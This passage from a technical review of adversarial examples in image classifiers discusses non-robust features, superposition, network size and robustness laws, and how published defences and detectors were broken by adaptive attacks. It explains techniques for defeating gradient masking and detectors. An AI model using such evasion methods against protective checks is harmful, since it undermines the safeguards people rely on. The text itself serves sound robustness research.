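Ilyas and colleagues also made the opposite change to the data, using an adversarially trained network to build new images that contained mainly the features that network used. An ordinary network trained on these images was accurate on the original test photographs and fairly robust. When they built the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. The choice of training images can therefore make a network more robust without any change to the training method.

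The same account could also explain transfer. Networks trained on similar data should pick up similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features will fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled pictures. The architectures that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

These experiments used much larger networks than the ones discussed here, and the evidence for small networks is mostly theoretical. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) study a two-layer convolutional network on artificial data in which the robust features are sparse and the non-robust ones dense. They prove that ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust features, and that changes which reverse those features fool the network. *Feature Purification* (2020) proves that,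 in certain ReLU networks, ordinary training finds features that work well on new data but are still non-robust, so a shortage of training examples can't be the cause of the vulnerability. Engstrom and colleagues also mention experiments in which Goh used linear models to show useful non-robust features in real data sets.

### Adversarial examples with no useful features

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. He trained eleven networks on the same task and attacked one of them. At each step, the attack changed the image to bring that network closer to predicting the target class while the other ten still classified the image correctly. The resulting change excludes any feature of the target class that the networks share and exploits only the peculiarities of the attacked network.

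He compared this attack with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and repeated the experiment with wrong labels:

| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on unaltered photographs after training on the mislabelled pictures | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The 2.5 per cent is worse than guessing because the new network learned the wrong labels in its training set. It gave most dogs the label that dogs had in that set.

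Nakkiran also describes data that have no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. Every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise in each pixel, and one label in ten is wrong. If black is written as −1 and white as 1, a simple linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a large network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on nearly every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the training data, but became fragile when its decision boundary bent around the mislabelled images.

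He also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. If a robust feature's values are changed only on images that never occur in the data, the feature stays just as useful, but an attacker can now reverse it by moving to one of those images. Every data set therefore has non-robust features under this definition, and we can't learn anything about the data from their existence. This is a sound criticism of the definition, but it doesn't undermine the experiment with wrong labels. A new network couldn't learn anything about ordinary photographs from a feature that an attacker could reverse only on images outside the data.

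Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features, only to claim that repairing a network's quirks won't remove the examples that do come from useful features. They add that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer, as their explanation of transfer predicts. This reply is persuasive, but it defends a more modest claim than their paper's title suggests. Ordinary PGD exploits useful features at least some of the time, while Nakkiran's attack shows that a network can have many other weaknesses. Neither experiment measures how much of a network's fragility would remain if it used only robust features.

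The general usefulness of the non-robust features is also uncertain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) notes that the original experiments covered only supervised learning, in which networks train on labelled examples. It re-examines the features under other kinds of training, including self-supervised learning, which needs no labels.

### Five features in two dimensions

The other explanation is that attackers exploit overlap between the features a network stores. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied small networks that represent more features than a layer has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, so if it stores five features, some of them must overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up part of those that overlap with it, which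 researchers call interference. This does little harm on ordinary inputs if only a few features are present at once, but an attacker can change many features together so that their interference adds up.

Suppose a network receives five numbers, one for each of five classes, and has to name the class with the largest number. It first compresses the numbers into two dimensions, where the five classes have directions of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle at 72 degrees to each other. It then reads each class's logit along that class's direction. Two directions 72 degrees apart overlap by 0.31, and two directions 144 degrees apart by −0.81, so the first two logits are

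z₁ = x₁ + 0.31(x₂ + x₅) − 0.81(x₃ + x₄)

z₂ = x₂ + 0.31(x₁ + x₃) − 0.81(x₄ + x₅)

An attacker who wants the network to answer 2 instead of 1 has to raise z₂ − z₁. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the effect of each input on this difference:

(−0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0, −1.12)

Under an ℓ₂ budget, the best change is proportional to this list. The attacker lowers input 1 and raises input 2, as expected, but changes inputs 3 and 5 even more, even though neither is relevant to the choice between classes 1 and 2. Raising input 3 helps because its direction is close to class 2's and points away from class 1's. Inputs 3 and 5 account for 72 per cent of the attack's total effect.

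For the input (1, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.2), the logits are 1.25 for class 1 and 0.75 for class 2, so the network correctly outputs class 1. Adding 0.15 times the list changes the input to roughly (0.90, 0.70, 0.17, 0, 0.03). The logits are now 0.99 and 1.01, so the network outputs class 2, although the first number in the input is still clearly the largest.

With five hidden units, the network could give each class a direction at right angles to all the others, and each logit would equal its own input. The attacker's best change would then be proportional to (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and it would flip the answer only after making the second number larger than the first. The right answer would then be 2, so the attacker wouldn't have fooled the network. The smallest such change has length 0.28, about the same as the successful attack on the compressed network. In this example, superposition doesn't make the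 change much shorter, but it does make the network's new answer wrong.

### Experiments that vary the amount of superposition

Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks became easier to attack as they stored more features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated and extended this experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their networks were trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct all 100. Such networks store more features when each one is rarely present, so the researchers controlled superposition by varying how often each feature appeared. They trained 30 networks and attacked each with a change one tenth as long as a typical input.

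More superposition generally meant larger errors under attack. The exception was an arrangement in which pairs of features share a dimension and point in opposite directions, which was less vulnerable than expected from the trend. Gorton and Lewis then made new networks more robust by training them on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs, and these networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the networks they compared in detail, features interfered with each other about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

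These experiments have two weaknesses. Varying how often features appear changes the data as well as the network, although Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have hidden the effect rather than produced it. The networks also reconstruct their inputs instead of classifying them, so "vulnerable" here means that an attack makes the reconstruction worse, not that it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

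Gorton and Lewis also studied a real classifier, the large image network ResNet18. Nobody can count its features directly or adjust its superposition, so they estimated superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features at a time. Gorton and Lewis reasoned that this should be harder when the layer has more superposition. The autoencoders rebuilt activity more accurately for versions of ResNet18 that had undergone adversarial training, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. PGD raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351.

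In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution that other differences between the networks might explain the better reconstruction. They also describe a 2025 study in which Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features differently and found that it can rise as a network becomes more robust, depending on task difficulty and network size. The ResNet18 result is therefore weak evidence that robustness reduces superposition, and it can't show that superposition causes fragility.

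*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses classifiers much like the five-class example. The networks add up the evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. This lets a computer recalculate the right answer after an attack and discard any attack that changed it, which it can't do for handwritten digits.

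The researchers compared the input changes found by PGD with the best changes predicted from the overlaps between features. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. These figures are less impressive than they look, because in a linear network the two kinds of change should agree whether or not the features overlap. The predicted change is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and PGD follows a closely related gradient.

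Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data and tested whether attacks on one network also worked on another. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their class directions differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When the inputs tended to appear in fixed pairs, the arrangements were more alike, and 33 per cent transferred. When each class tended to appear with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98 per cent transferred. Rotating all the directions together does not change the best attack, which depends only on how the directions overlap.

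In the five-class example, an attack still works on a second network if its classes lie in the same order around the circle. If classes 3 and 4 have swapped places, raising input 3 no longer helps the attacker.

The researchers also gave some networks as many dimensions as classes. These networks learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks on them succeeded. This is good evidence that interference caused the errors in the narrower networks. But the task is unusually easy in one respect, since a network with enough dimensions can calculate the right answer exactly, whereas no network has an exact rule for recognising a cat.

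### Whether superposition is the main cause

Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main explanation for adversarial examples. They argue that it could account for every related phenomenon they know of, including transfer and the noise-like appearance of the changes, but they admit that their experiments can't measure how much it contributes in real networks. Stevinson and colleagues claim more narrowly that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial examples.

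The evidence favours the narrower claim, and some of it comes from the simplest networks. Logistic regression on 3s and 7s has 784 inputs and reads only one direction, so it doesn't have to pack several features into too few dimensions. It still misclassified 99 per cent of the digits that Goodfellow and colleagues altered. If the theory explained this by counting more visual features than pixels, the same would be true of nearly any image classifier, and the theory would no longer predict which ones are fragile. Vardi and colleagues' fragile network is another counterexample. It gives each input its own hidden unit, so nothing overlaps, and it is fragile because training favours small weights and biases.

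The image experiments by Stevinson and colleagues don't establish superposition as the main cause either. They trained vision transformers, a type of large image network, and forced the last layer before the answer through a narrow bottleneck. With 2 dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the classes other than the original and the new one, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Interference therefore shapes an attack much more when the bottleneck is tight than when there is enough room. According to Shi and colleagues, the networks' robustness was low and roughly the same at every width, so adding dimensions reduced the interference without making the networks much harder to fool.

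A network can also use fewer dimensions than its size allows. In further tests without a bottleneck, Stevinson and colleagues increased the penalty that keeps weights small. As they did, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Superposition may matter even in layers that look wide enough to avoid it, though these tests also measured the pattern of an attack rather than how easily it succeeded.

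### How these accounts fit with data and geometry

Most of these explanations can be true together because they describe different steps. Data may contain useful patterns that a slight change can reverse. Training can favour those patterns over more robust ones, and a narrow layer can make the learned patterns interfere. With many inputs or features, an attacker can then combine many small effects, as in the attack on a linear classifier. Stevinson and colleagues accept that near-linear behaviour makes gradient attacks possible, and use superposition to explain which directions are most sensitive.

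Under both accounts, transfer also comes from the training data, so either would help explain why sharing training data mattered more than sharing an architecture in Szegedy and colleagues' comparison of digit networks.

Superposition can even explain part of the experiment with wrong labels. In the five-class example, attacks of equal length from the four other classes towards class 2 produce an average change proportional to (0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81). This change raises input 2 the most, so a new network trained on the altered inputs could learn to associate input 2 with class 2. The example explains less when every input labelled 2 started as a 1, because the attack then raises input 3 more than input 2. That gives no reason to expect the 43.7 per cent accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues found.

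The accounts disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's robustness in terms of the feature and the attacker's budget, regardless of how a network stores the feature. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in a network that gives it a separate direction and fragile in one where it interferes with other features. Testing this in a real classifier would require changing how the network stores a feature without changing what it learns. Gorton and Lewis say that no method yet exists for controlling superposition in real networks.

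## Whether small networks are easier to fool than large ones

Size matters much more after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Attackers can fool ordinarily trained networks of every size with small changes to an image, and larger networks aren't consistently harder to fool. Adversarial training can make a network much more resistant, but only if the network is large enough. Some very small networks trained this way give the same answer for every image.

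### Measures of ease

"Easier to fool" can mean that the attacker needs a smaller change to the image, fewer gradient steps or queries, or less knowledge of the network. It can also mean that an attacker with a fixed budget, the largest change allowed, succeeds on more images. These measures can rank networks differently. Suppose that, on the same three images, the smallest changes that fool network A are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40, and those that fool network B are all 0.15. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker fools A on two images and B on none. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker fools A on two images and B on all three. B also needs a smaller change on average, 0.15 compared with 0.17.

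The number of steps an attack takes can also change which network is easier to fool. The tiny ReLU network from earlier outputs "yes" for the input (0.4, 0.6). PGD with random starts can flip that output once ε exceeds 0.325, but FGSM can't until ε exceeds 0.5, because its single step goes in a poor direction. For a linear classifier that needs a change of 0.4, FGSM finds that change in its one step. The ReLU network is therefore easier to fool than the linear classifier with PGD, but harder with FGSM.

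The number of queries an attacker needs may depend little on the network's size, because estimating a gradient pixel by pixel takes the same number of queries no matter how many hidden units the network has.

### Ordinary training

Mądry and colleagues enlarged a small convolutional network for MNIST and found that size alone gave it some extra resistance to one-step attacks, mainly at small budgets. But their main network, with about 3 million parameters (adjustable numbers), still classified only 6.4 per cent of digits correctly under FGSM at ε = 0.3. More units may not help in theory either, since the theorem by Frei and colleagues about clustered data holds for any number of hidden units.

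Much larger image classifiers are also easy to fool. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, tested four of them with a white-box attack called RisingAttacK. Like DeepFool, the attack uses a linear approximation of the network and updates that approximation at every step. It finds the directions of change that most affect the ranking of the labels, and combines them into a small change that should produce the ranking the attacker wants.

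RisingAttacK can dictate up to 30 labels in order, but the simplest version only puts one chosen wrong label first. The researchers tried this on 1,000 photographs that all four networks classified correctly, with five random wrong labels for each. They compared the results with those of an older attack, QuadAttacK, at 60 steps each:

| Network | Parameters (approximate) | QuadAttacK: success, average ℓ₂ change | RisingAttacK: success, average ℓ₂ change |
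|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 8 million | 100%, 1.52 | 100%, 0.70 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 99.96%, 1.44 | 99.9%, 0.61 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 99.98%, 1.57 | 93.9%, 0.44 |
| DeiT-B | 86 million | 100%, 1.39 | 97.9%, 0.33 |

(The paper appears to have swapped its headings for ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, since a change can't be shorter in ℓ₁ than in ℓ₂.)

RisingAttacK succeeded slightly less often on the two larger networks, but when it did succeed, it needed smaller changes on average than it did for the smaller networks. These averages leave out failed attempts, which might have needed larger changes. QuadAttacK fooled ViT-B, one of the larger networks, almost every time, so most of RisingAttacK's failures on ViT-B happened because the attack was weak, not because the network was hard to fool. QuadAttacK also needed a slightly larger change for ViT-B than for either of the smaller networks, which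 is the opposite of RisingAttacK's result.

Even the smallest of these networks has about a thousand times as many parameters as a linear digit classifier. Fooling Carlini and Wagner's much smaller MNIST network took an average ℓ₂ change of 1.36 for the easiest wrong digit, roughly two to four times what RisingAttacK needed on these networks. The comparison isn't a fair test of size, because an ImageNet photograph gives the attacker 192 times as many values to change, but such figures give little support to the claim that size makes a network safe.

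*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) seems to contradict this. It reports that average attack success falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, from 47 per cent at 10 million to 21 per cent at a billion on its fitted line. But the average covers random changes, geometric masks, inserted objects and two standard collections of distorted or restyled photographs, none of which appears to use the gradient of the network under test. The trend is therefore good evidence that larger networks cope better with unusual images, but very weak evidence about how they fare against an attacker who has the weights.

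### Adversarial training on small networks

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and his co-authors explain why the simplest networks can't learn to resist attacks well. A linear classifier can't be constant near its training points and still give different outputs for different points. Its logit changes at the same rate everywhere, so the slope that separates a 3 from a 7 is also present right next to the 3. With a hidden layer, the output can stay flat around each digit and change in between.

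A flat output isn't enough on its own, because the attacker only has to reach the boundary. A hidden layer also lets the boundary bend, which can move it further from the data. Suppose one class has training points at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the other has one at (2, 1). The best straight boundary is x₂ = 0.5, which an attacker can cross by changing x₂ by just over 0.5. A network with two hidden units can compute ReLU(x₁ − 2) + ReLU(2 − x₁), the distance of x₁ from 2, and choose the second class when this is less than 1. The attacker then has to change x₁ by at least 1.

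Goodfellow and his co-authors found that their maxout network, with 240 units per layer, still made errors on adversarial versions of its own training images. After they enlarged it to 1,600 units per layer, adversarial training reduced its error under FGSM to the 17.9 per cent reported earlier. They also changed the rule for when to stop training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from size.

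Mądry and colleagues ran a better test, because they varied size systematically. Their smallest network has two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters and a fully connected layer of 64 units, for a total of about 13,500 parameters. They kept doubling all three numbers, which roughly quadruples the parameters each time. They trained networks of each size on ordinary digits, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples, with ε = 0.3.

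Under PGD training, the small networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, read the robust accuracies off the published graph. Robust accuracy jumps from about 10 per cent to about 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters, then rises more slowly to about 95 per cent at 3 million.

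A network that gives each digit a probability of 0.1, whatever the image, has a loss of 2.3, and no attacker can raise it. If an attacker can make a small network confidently wrong about most digits, the network's loss will be higher than 2.3, and training can lower it by making the network ignore the image and give every digit the same probability.

The result also shows why attack success rates need careful interpretation. If a network always answers 1, no change to the image alters its answer, so attacks on the images it gets right never succeed, yet its robust accuracy is only about 10 per cent.

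The threshold of 200,000 parameters applies to one design, one data set and a large ε. A smaller network would presumably be enough for a smaller ε. Size alone wasn't sufficient, because the networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle only that narrow set of images and had no resistance to PGD.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke proved a theorem that may explain why resistance takes so many parameters. It concerns a network's Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope of its output anywhere. If L is small, a small change to the input can't change the output much. For a network with p parameters that fits n training examples with d input values each, the theorem states that, apart from constants and logarithms,

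L ≥ (g/σ) · √(nd/p)

Here σ² is the amount of noise in the labels, and g is how far the network's average squared error on the training data falls below that noise. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- A small change to the parameters changes the network's output only slightly, and no parameter is enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of the concentration of measure described earlier: any function with a gentle slope has nearly the same value on almost all of them. The theorem also allows mixtures of distributions that satisfy this.
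- The labels contain some noise, so that no function of the input can predict them perfectly.

The proof works by counting functions. Suppose a function with slope at most L is fixed, and the n examples are then given random labels of 1 or −1. By isoperimetry the function is nearly constant, so it is unlikely to match both kinds of label, and the probability that it matches all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

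MNIST has 60,000 training images (n) of 784 pixels each (d). With one parameter per image (p = n), √(nd/p) is 28. Reducing it to 1 takes nd parameters, or about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke also show that about this many are enough on suitable data, because a network can store every training example and place a smooth bump around each one.

47 million parameters is far more than Mądry and colleagues' networks needed to become robust. Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing the 784 pixels with an "effective dimension", the number of ways in which digits really vary. If that number is between 15 and 150, the law predicts 1 million to 10 million parameters, compared with 200,000 to 3 million in the experiment. They rightly call the comparison "highly speculative". The effective dimension is uncertain by a factor of ten, the theorem measures changes in ℓ₂ while the experiment used ℓ∞, and the theorem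 concerns errors on training images, not new ones.

A more serious limit is that L describes only the place where the function is steepest. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an extremely small average squared gradient, so the steep places may be very rare. The law therefore doesn't imply that a small network is easy to fool on a typical image. It also doesn't apply to a network that stops training before it fits the noise.

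Das and colleagues later extended the law from squared error to the losses that classifiers commonly use, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026). *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for general data, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough, without the factor of d. If this holds for real images, the law gives much less reason to think that small networks must be fragile.

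### A model from statistical physics

Thériault (2026), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, offers a different reason why size might help. He studied a dense Hopfield network, a kind of memory that takes a corrupted pattern of 1s and −1s and adjusts the entries until it settles on a pattern it has learned. (The chapter shares its title with *Dense Hopfield Networks in the Teacher-Student Setting* (2024), so the result is probably older than the thesis.)

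In his model, the network stores many noisy examples of one hidden pattern and should settle on the pattern itself. An attacker takes the hidden pattern, replaces a fraction ε of its entries with those of a single stored example, and tries to make the network settle on that example. The pull towards the example is proportional to ε^(p−1), where p now means the number of entries that interact at once. The pull towards the hidden pattern is proportional to ηα(1 − ε)^(p−1), where α grows with the number of stored examples and η depends on how noisy they are. The two pulls balance at

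ε* = (ηα)^(1/(p−1)) / [(ηα)^(1/(p−1)) + 1]

and the network resists any smaller attack. With p = 4 and ηα = 1, the attacker has to replace half of the entries. With eight times as many stored examples, the attacker has to replace two thirds. All the examples together support the hidden pattern, while the attacker has only one example to work with. Thériault's simulations with p = 4 agree well with the formula.

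He treats the stored examples as equivalent to a network's weights, and suggests that large networks may be more robust for the same reason. But the model is very different from real classifiers. It has only one hidden pattern, so there is no second class for the attacker to aim at. The stored examples are also the training data, so the effect of a larger network can't be separated from that of more data.

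The explanation also depends on attacks working through a small number of weights, and Thériault leaves open whether they do. In random ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues found an attack direction that works for many inputs, and it combines the weights of every hidden unit. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) also warns against assuming that other networks share the robustness of dense memories.

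### Size among networks built to resist attacks

Recent measurements on large networks fit the view that size helps after adversarial training but matters less than other choices. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports tests on classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. The tests used AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attack methods, with the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the same ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for every network.

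| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 26.3 | 74.5% | 43.1% |
| XCiT-M12 | 46.4 | 75.3% | 47.0% |
| XCiT-L12 | 103.8 | 75.8% | 49.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T-ConvStem | 28.6 | 73.4% | 50.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S-ConvStem | 50.3 | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Swin-B, 2022 version | 87.8 | 75.3% | 38.8% |
| Swin-B, 2024 version | 87.8 | 79.1% | 53.1% |

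Within the XCiT family, quadrupling the parameters raised robust accuracy by 6.5 percentage points but accuracy on unaltered images by only 1.3. The two Swin-B networks have the same number of parameters, yet their robust accuracies are 14.3 points apart. The smaller ConvNeXt network did about as well as an XCiT network more than three times its size. Bubeck and Sellke's lowest estimate for ImageNet is 10 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the largest network here has, so these results are not a test of that prediction.

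Which network is most robust also depends on the task. In experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet50 was the most robust network in seven of eight tests on pictures of seeds and food. An adversarially trained MobileNet, a much smaller network designed for phones, was the most robust on AI-generated pictures at the two smallest image sizes. A designer who has to keep a network small can therefore still make it considerably more robust through the choice of architecture and training, provided the network is large enough for adversarial training to work.

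## Defences and attackers who know them

Most published defences against adversarial examples have failed against attackers who knew how the defence worked. Adversarial training has held up best, but it protects a network only partly, and mainly against the kind of change used in training.

### Testing with an informed attacker

When an attack fails, the network may be robust or the attack may have been unsuitable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one successful attack shows that a defence fails, whereas its inventors have to show that no attack can succeed. Without a mathematical proof, their best evidence is that people who understood the defence tried hard to break it and couldn't.

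An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. The attack is limited only by the stated threat model, meaning the budget and access the attacker is allowed. If the inventors then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack to test it. Slowing the attacker down doesn't count as protection, so a network that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

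A fair test also lets the attacker choose the best attack for each image. Suppose one attack fools a network only on the first half of the test images and another fools it only on the second half. Each attack alone leaves a robust accuracy of 50 per cent, but an attacker who can use both fools the network on every image, so the true robust accuracy is zero.

### Gradients that a defence hides

Some defences stop an attack only by making the gradient useless, while the adversarial examples remain. This is called gradient masking, and a network with a single input x can illustrate it. The network outputs "yes" when its score, 10(x − 0.49), is positive. At x = 0.6 the score is 1.1 and rises with x, so an attacker who wants a "no" lowers x. If the attacker can change x by up to 0.15, they can reach x = 0.45, where the score is −0.4.

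Suppose a defender multiplies the score by ten, then replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. The new curve is flat at 1 for every x above 0.5, falls steeply to −1 between 0.5 and 0.48, and stays there for lower x. At x = 0.6 the gradient is zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged, as does PGD if it starts from the original input. The network appears to resist both attacks, but it gives the same answer as before at every x, so 0.45 is still an adversarial example.

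An attacker who knows about the cut-off can ignore it and follow the gradient of the original score. Athalye and his co-authors developed similar remedies for common kinds of masking:

- If the defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding the pixels, the attacker runs that step normally when computing the answer but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a step that only cleans up the image slightly, it is often enough to treat its output as equal to its input.
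- If the defence makes random changes to the image or the network, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- If the defence runs the image through a long series of calculations, the gradient may shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker can search instead over images that the series leaves unchanged, which avoids computing a gradient through it.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence masks gradients:

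- A one-step attack works better than a repeated one.
- Examples computed on another network work better than those computed on the defended network itself.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

In the example with one input, random guessing would quickly expose the masking, because 13 per cent of the points within the budget give the wrong answer. But a defence can pass all five checks and still mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the checks as conclusive, particularly for defences that add random noise to the network.

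### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was an early defence that involved training two networks. The defender trains the first with its logits divided by a constant, T, before the softmax step, which makes the probabilities less extreme. This network might give an image a probability of 0.8 of being a 7 and 0.15 of being a 1. The defender then trains a second network of the same design on these probabilities instead of the plain label "7". The inventors hoped the second network would fit the training images less rigidly and so have fewer blind spots. In their tests, the defence cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

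Carlini and Wagner then fooled distilled networks on 100 per cent of images with the attack described earlier, which uses the logits instead of the training loss. The difference matters because the defender stops dividing the logits by T after training. If T is 20, a lead of 2 for the right digit during training becomes 40 in use. Any other digit then has a probability of at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the loss is almost perfectly flat around the image, like the cut-off score above, but the logits still have a usable gradient.

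They also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradient. They computed adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and these examples fooled the distilled network too. They argue that anyone who proposes a defence should show that it stops adversarial examples from transferring in this way.

### Detecting altered images

Other researchers tried to detect and reject altered images instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their inventors had reported, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was present. The inventors had mostly tested them on weak attacks. One detector caught 99 per cent of images altered by simple methods such as FGSM. Against a stronger attack, the best version Carlini and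 Wagner could train caught 81 per cent and rejected 28 per cent of unaltered images.

An attacker who knew how the detectors worked could defeat all ten. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two gave substantial protection, but only on simple images.

One of the ten defences was a second network trained to distinguish altered digits from ordinary ones. It caught 98 per cent of the altered digits when the attacker ignored it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with eleven outputs, one for each digit and one for "altered", which was the highest whenever the detector flagged the input. An image that made this function output a chosen wrong digit therefore fooled both networks. The attack succeeded every time, and the average ℓ₂ change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

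Blurring the image before classifying it was even easier to defeat. Replacing each pixel with the average of a 3-by-3 block corrected 80 per cent of the errors caused by an attacker who didn't expect it. But the blur is another convolutional layer, so an attacker who knows about the blur can include it when computing the gradient, and then needs no larger a change to the image than without the blur.

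The strongest detector ran the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off, and rejected an image if the answers varied too much. It still caught 60 per cent of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then looked for a change that made many of these thinned networks give the same wrong answer, and succeeded 98 per cent of the time, so the first attack had made the detector look much safer than it was. The average size of the change rose to 3.68 on MNIST, where it was close to visible, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, where it was still invisible.

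### How MNIST misled researchers

Several detectors worked on MNIST for reasons that had little to do with adversarial examples. One used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of patterns and ranks them by how much they vary across the data. The lowest-ranked patterns contributed far more to altered digits than to ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the edges of the images. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels are almost always zero, and the lowest-ranked patterns consist mostly of border pixels. The attacks had left faint grey marks on the border, which an attacker who knew about the detector could avoid. On CIFAR-10, there was no detectable difference between altered and unaltered photographs.

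Another detector measured how typical the activity in a network's last hidden layer was for the class the network had chosen. Attackers had to change MNIST images by an average of 3.81 to evade it, enough for people to begin to notice. The detector was useless on CIFAR-10, because it rated the altered photograph as more typical than the original 80 per cent of the time.

A defence can also look better than it is when it is compared with a poor baseline. One defence kept only the 25 highest-ranked patterns of each digit and passed them to a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units. This made the network nearly three times as hard to fool as the same network with all 784 inputs. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was even harder to fool and more accurate, so choosing a better architecture would have helped more than adding the defence.

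Carlini and Wagner therefore advise inventors of defences to test them on harder images than those in MNIST. This advice is awkward for anyone interested in small networks, since much of the evidence about them comes from MNIST.

### Two reviews of published defences

Athalye and his co-authors examined nine defences that the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations had accepted. The inventors of each had presented it as able to withstand an attacker with full access, but offered no proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six completely and one partly, within the budgets that the inventors had set. Some of the results were:

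| Defence | Accuracy under the inventors' attack | Accuracy under an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Turning each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing images or rebuilding them from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| Randomly resizing and padding images | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving each image towards a more typical one | 46% | 9% |

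The inventors of the random resizing dismissed an attack on all the possible sizes at once as "computationally impossible", but averaging the gradient over a sample of sizes was enough to break the defence. The 80 per cent in the second row should have seemed suspicious, because examples transferred from another network had already cut accuracy to 67 per cent. The encoding had also made the network easier to fool, since the final 30 per cent was well below the 47 per cent that Athalye and his colleagues measured for adversarial training alone with the same budget.

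The two defences that they could not break were both forms of adversarial training.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with a test against an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended network. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different strategies, so their result doesn't mean every defence of the time would fail. The 2018 review gives a better idea of the failure rate because it covered every defence of its kind from one conference.

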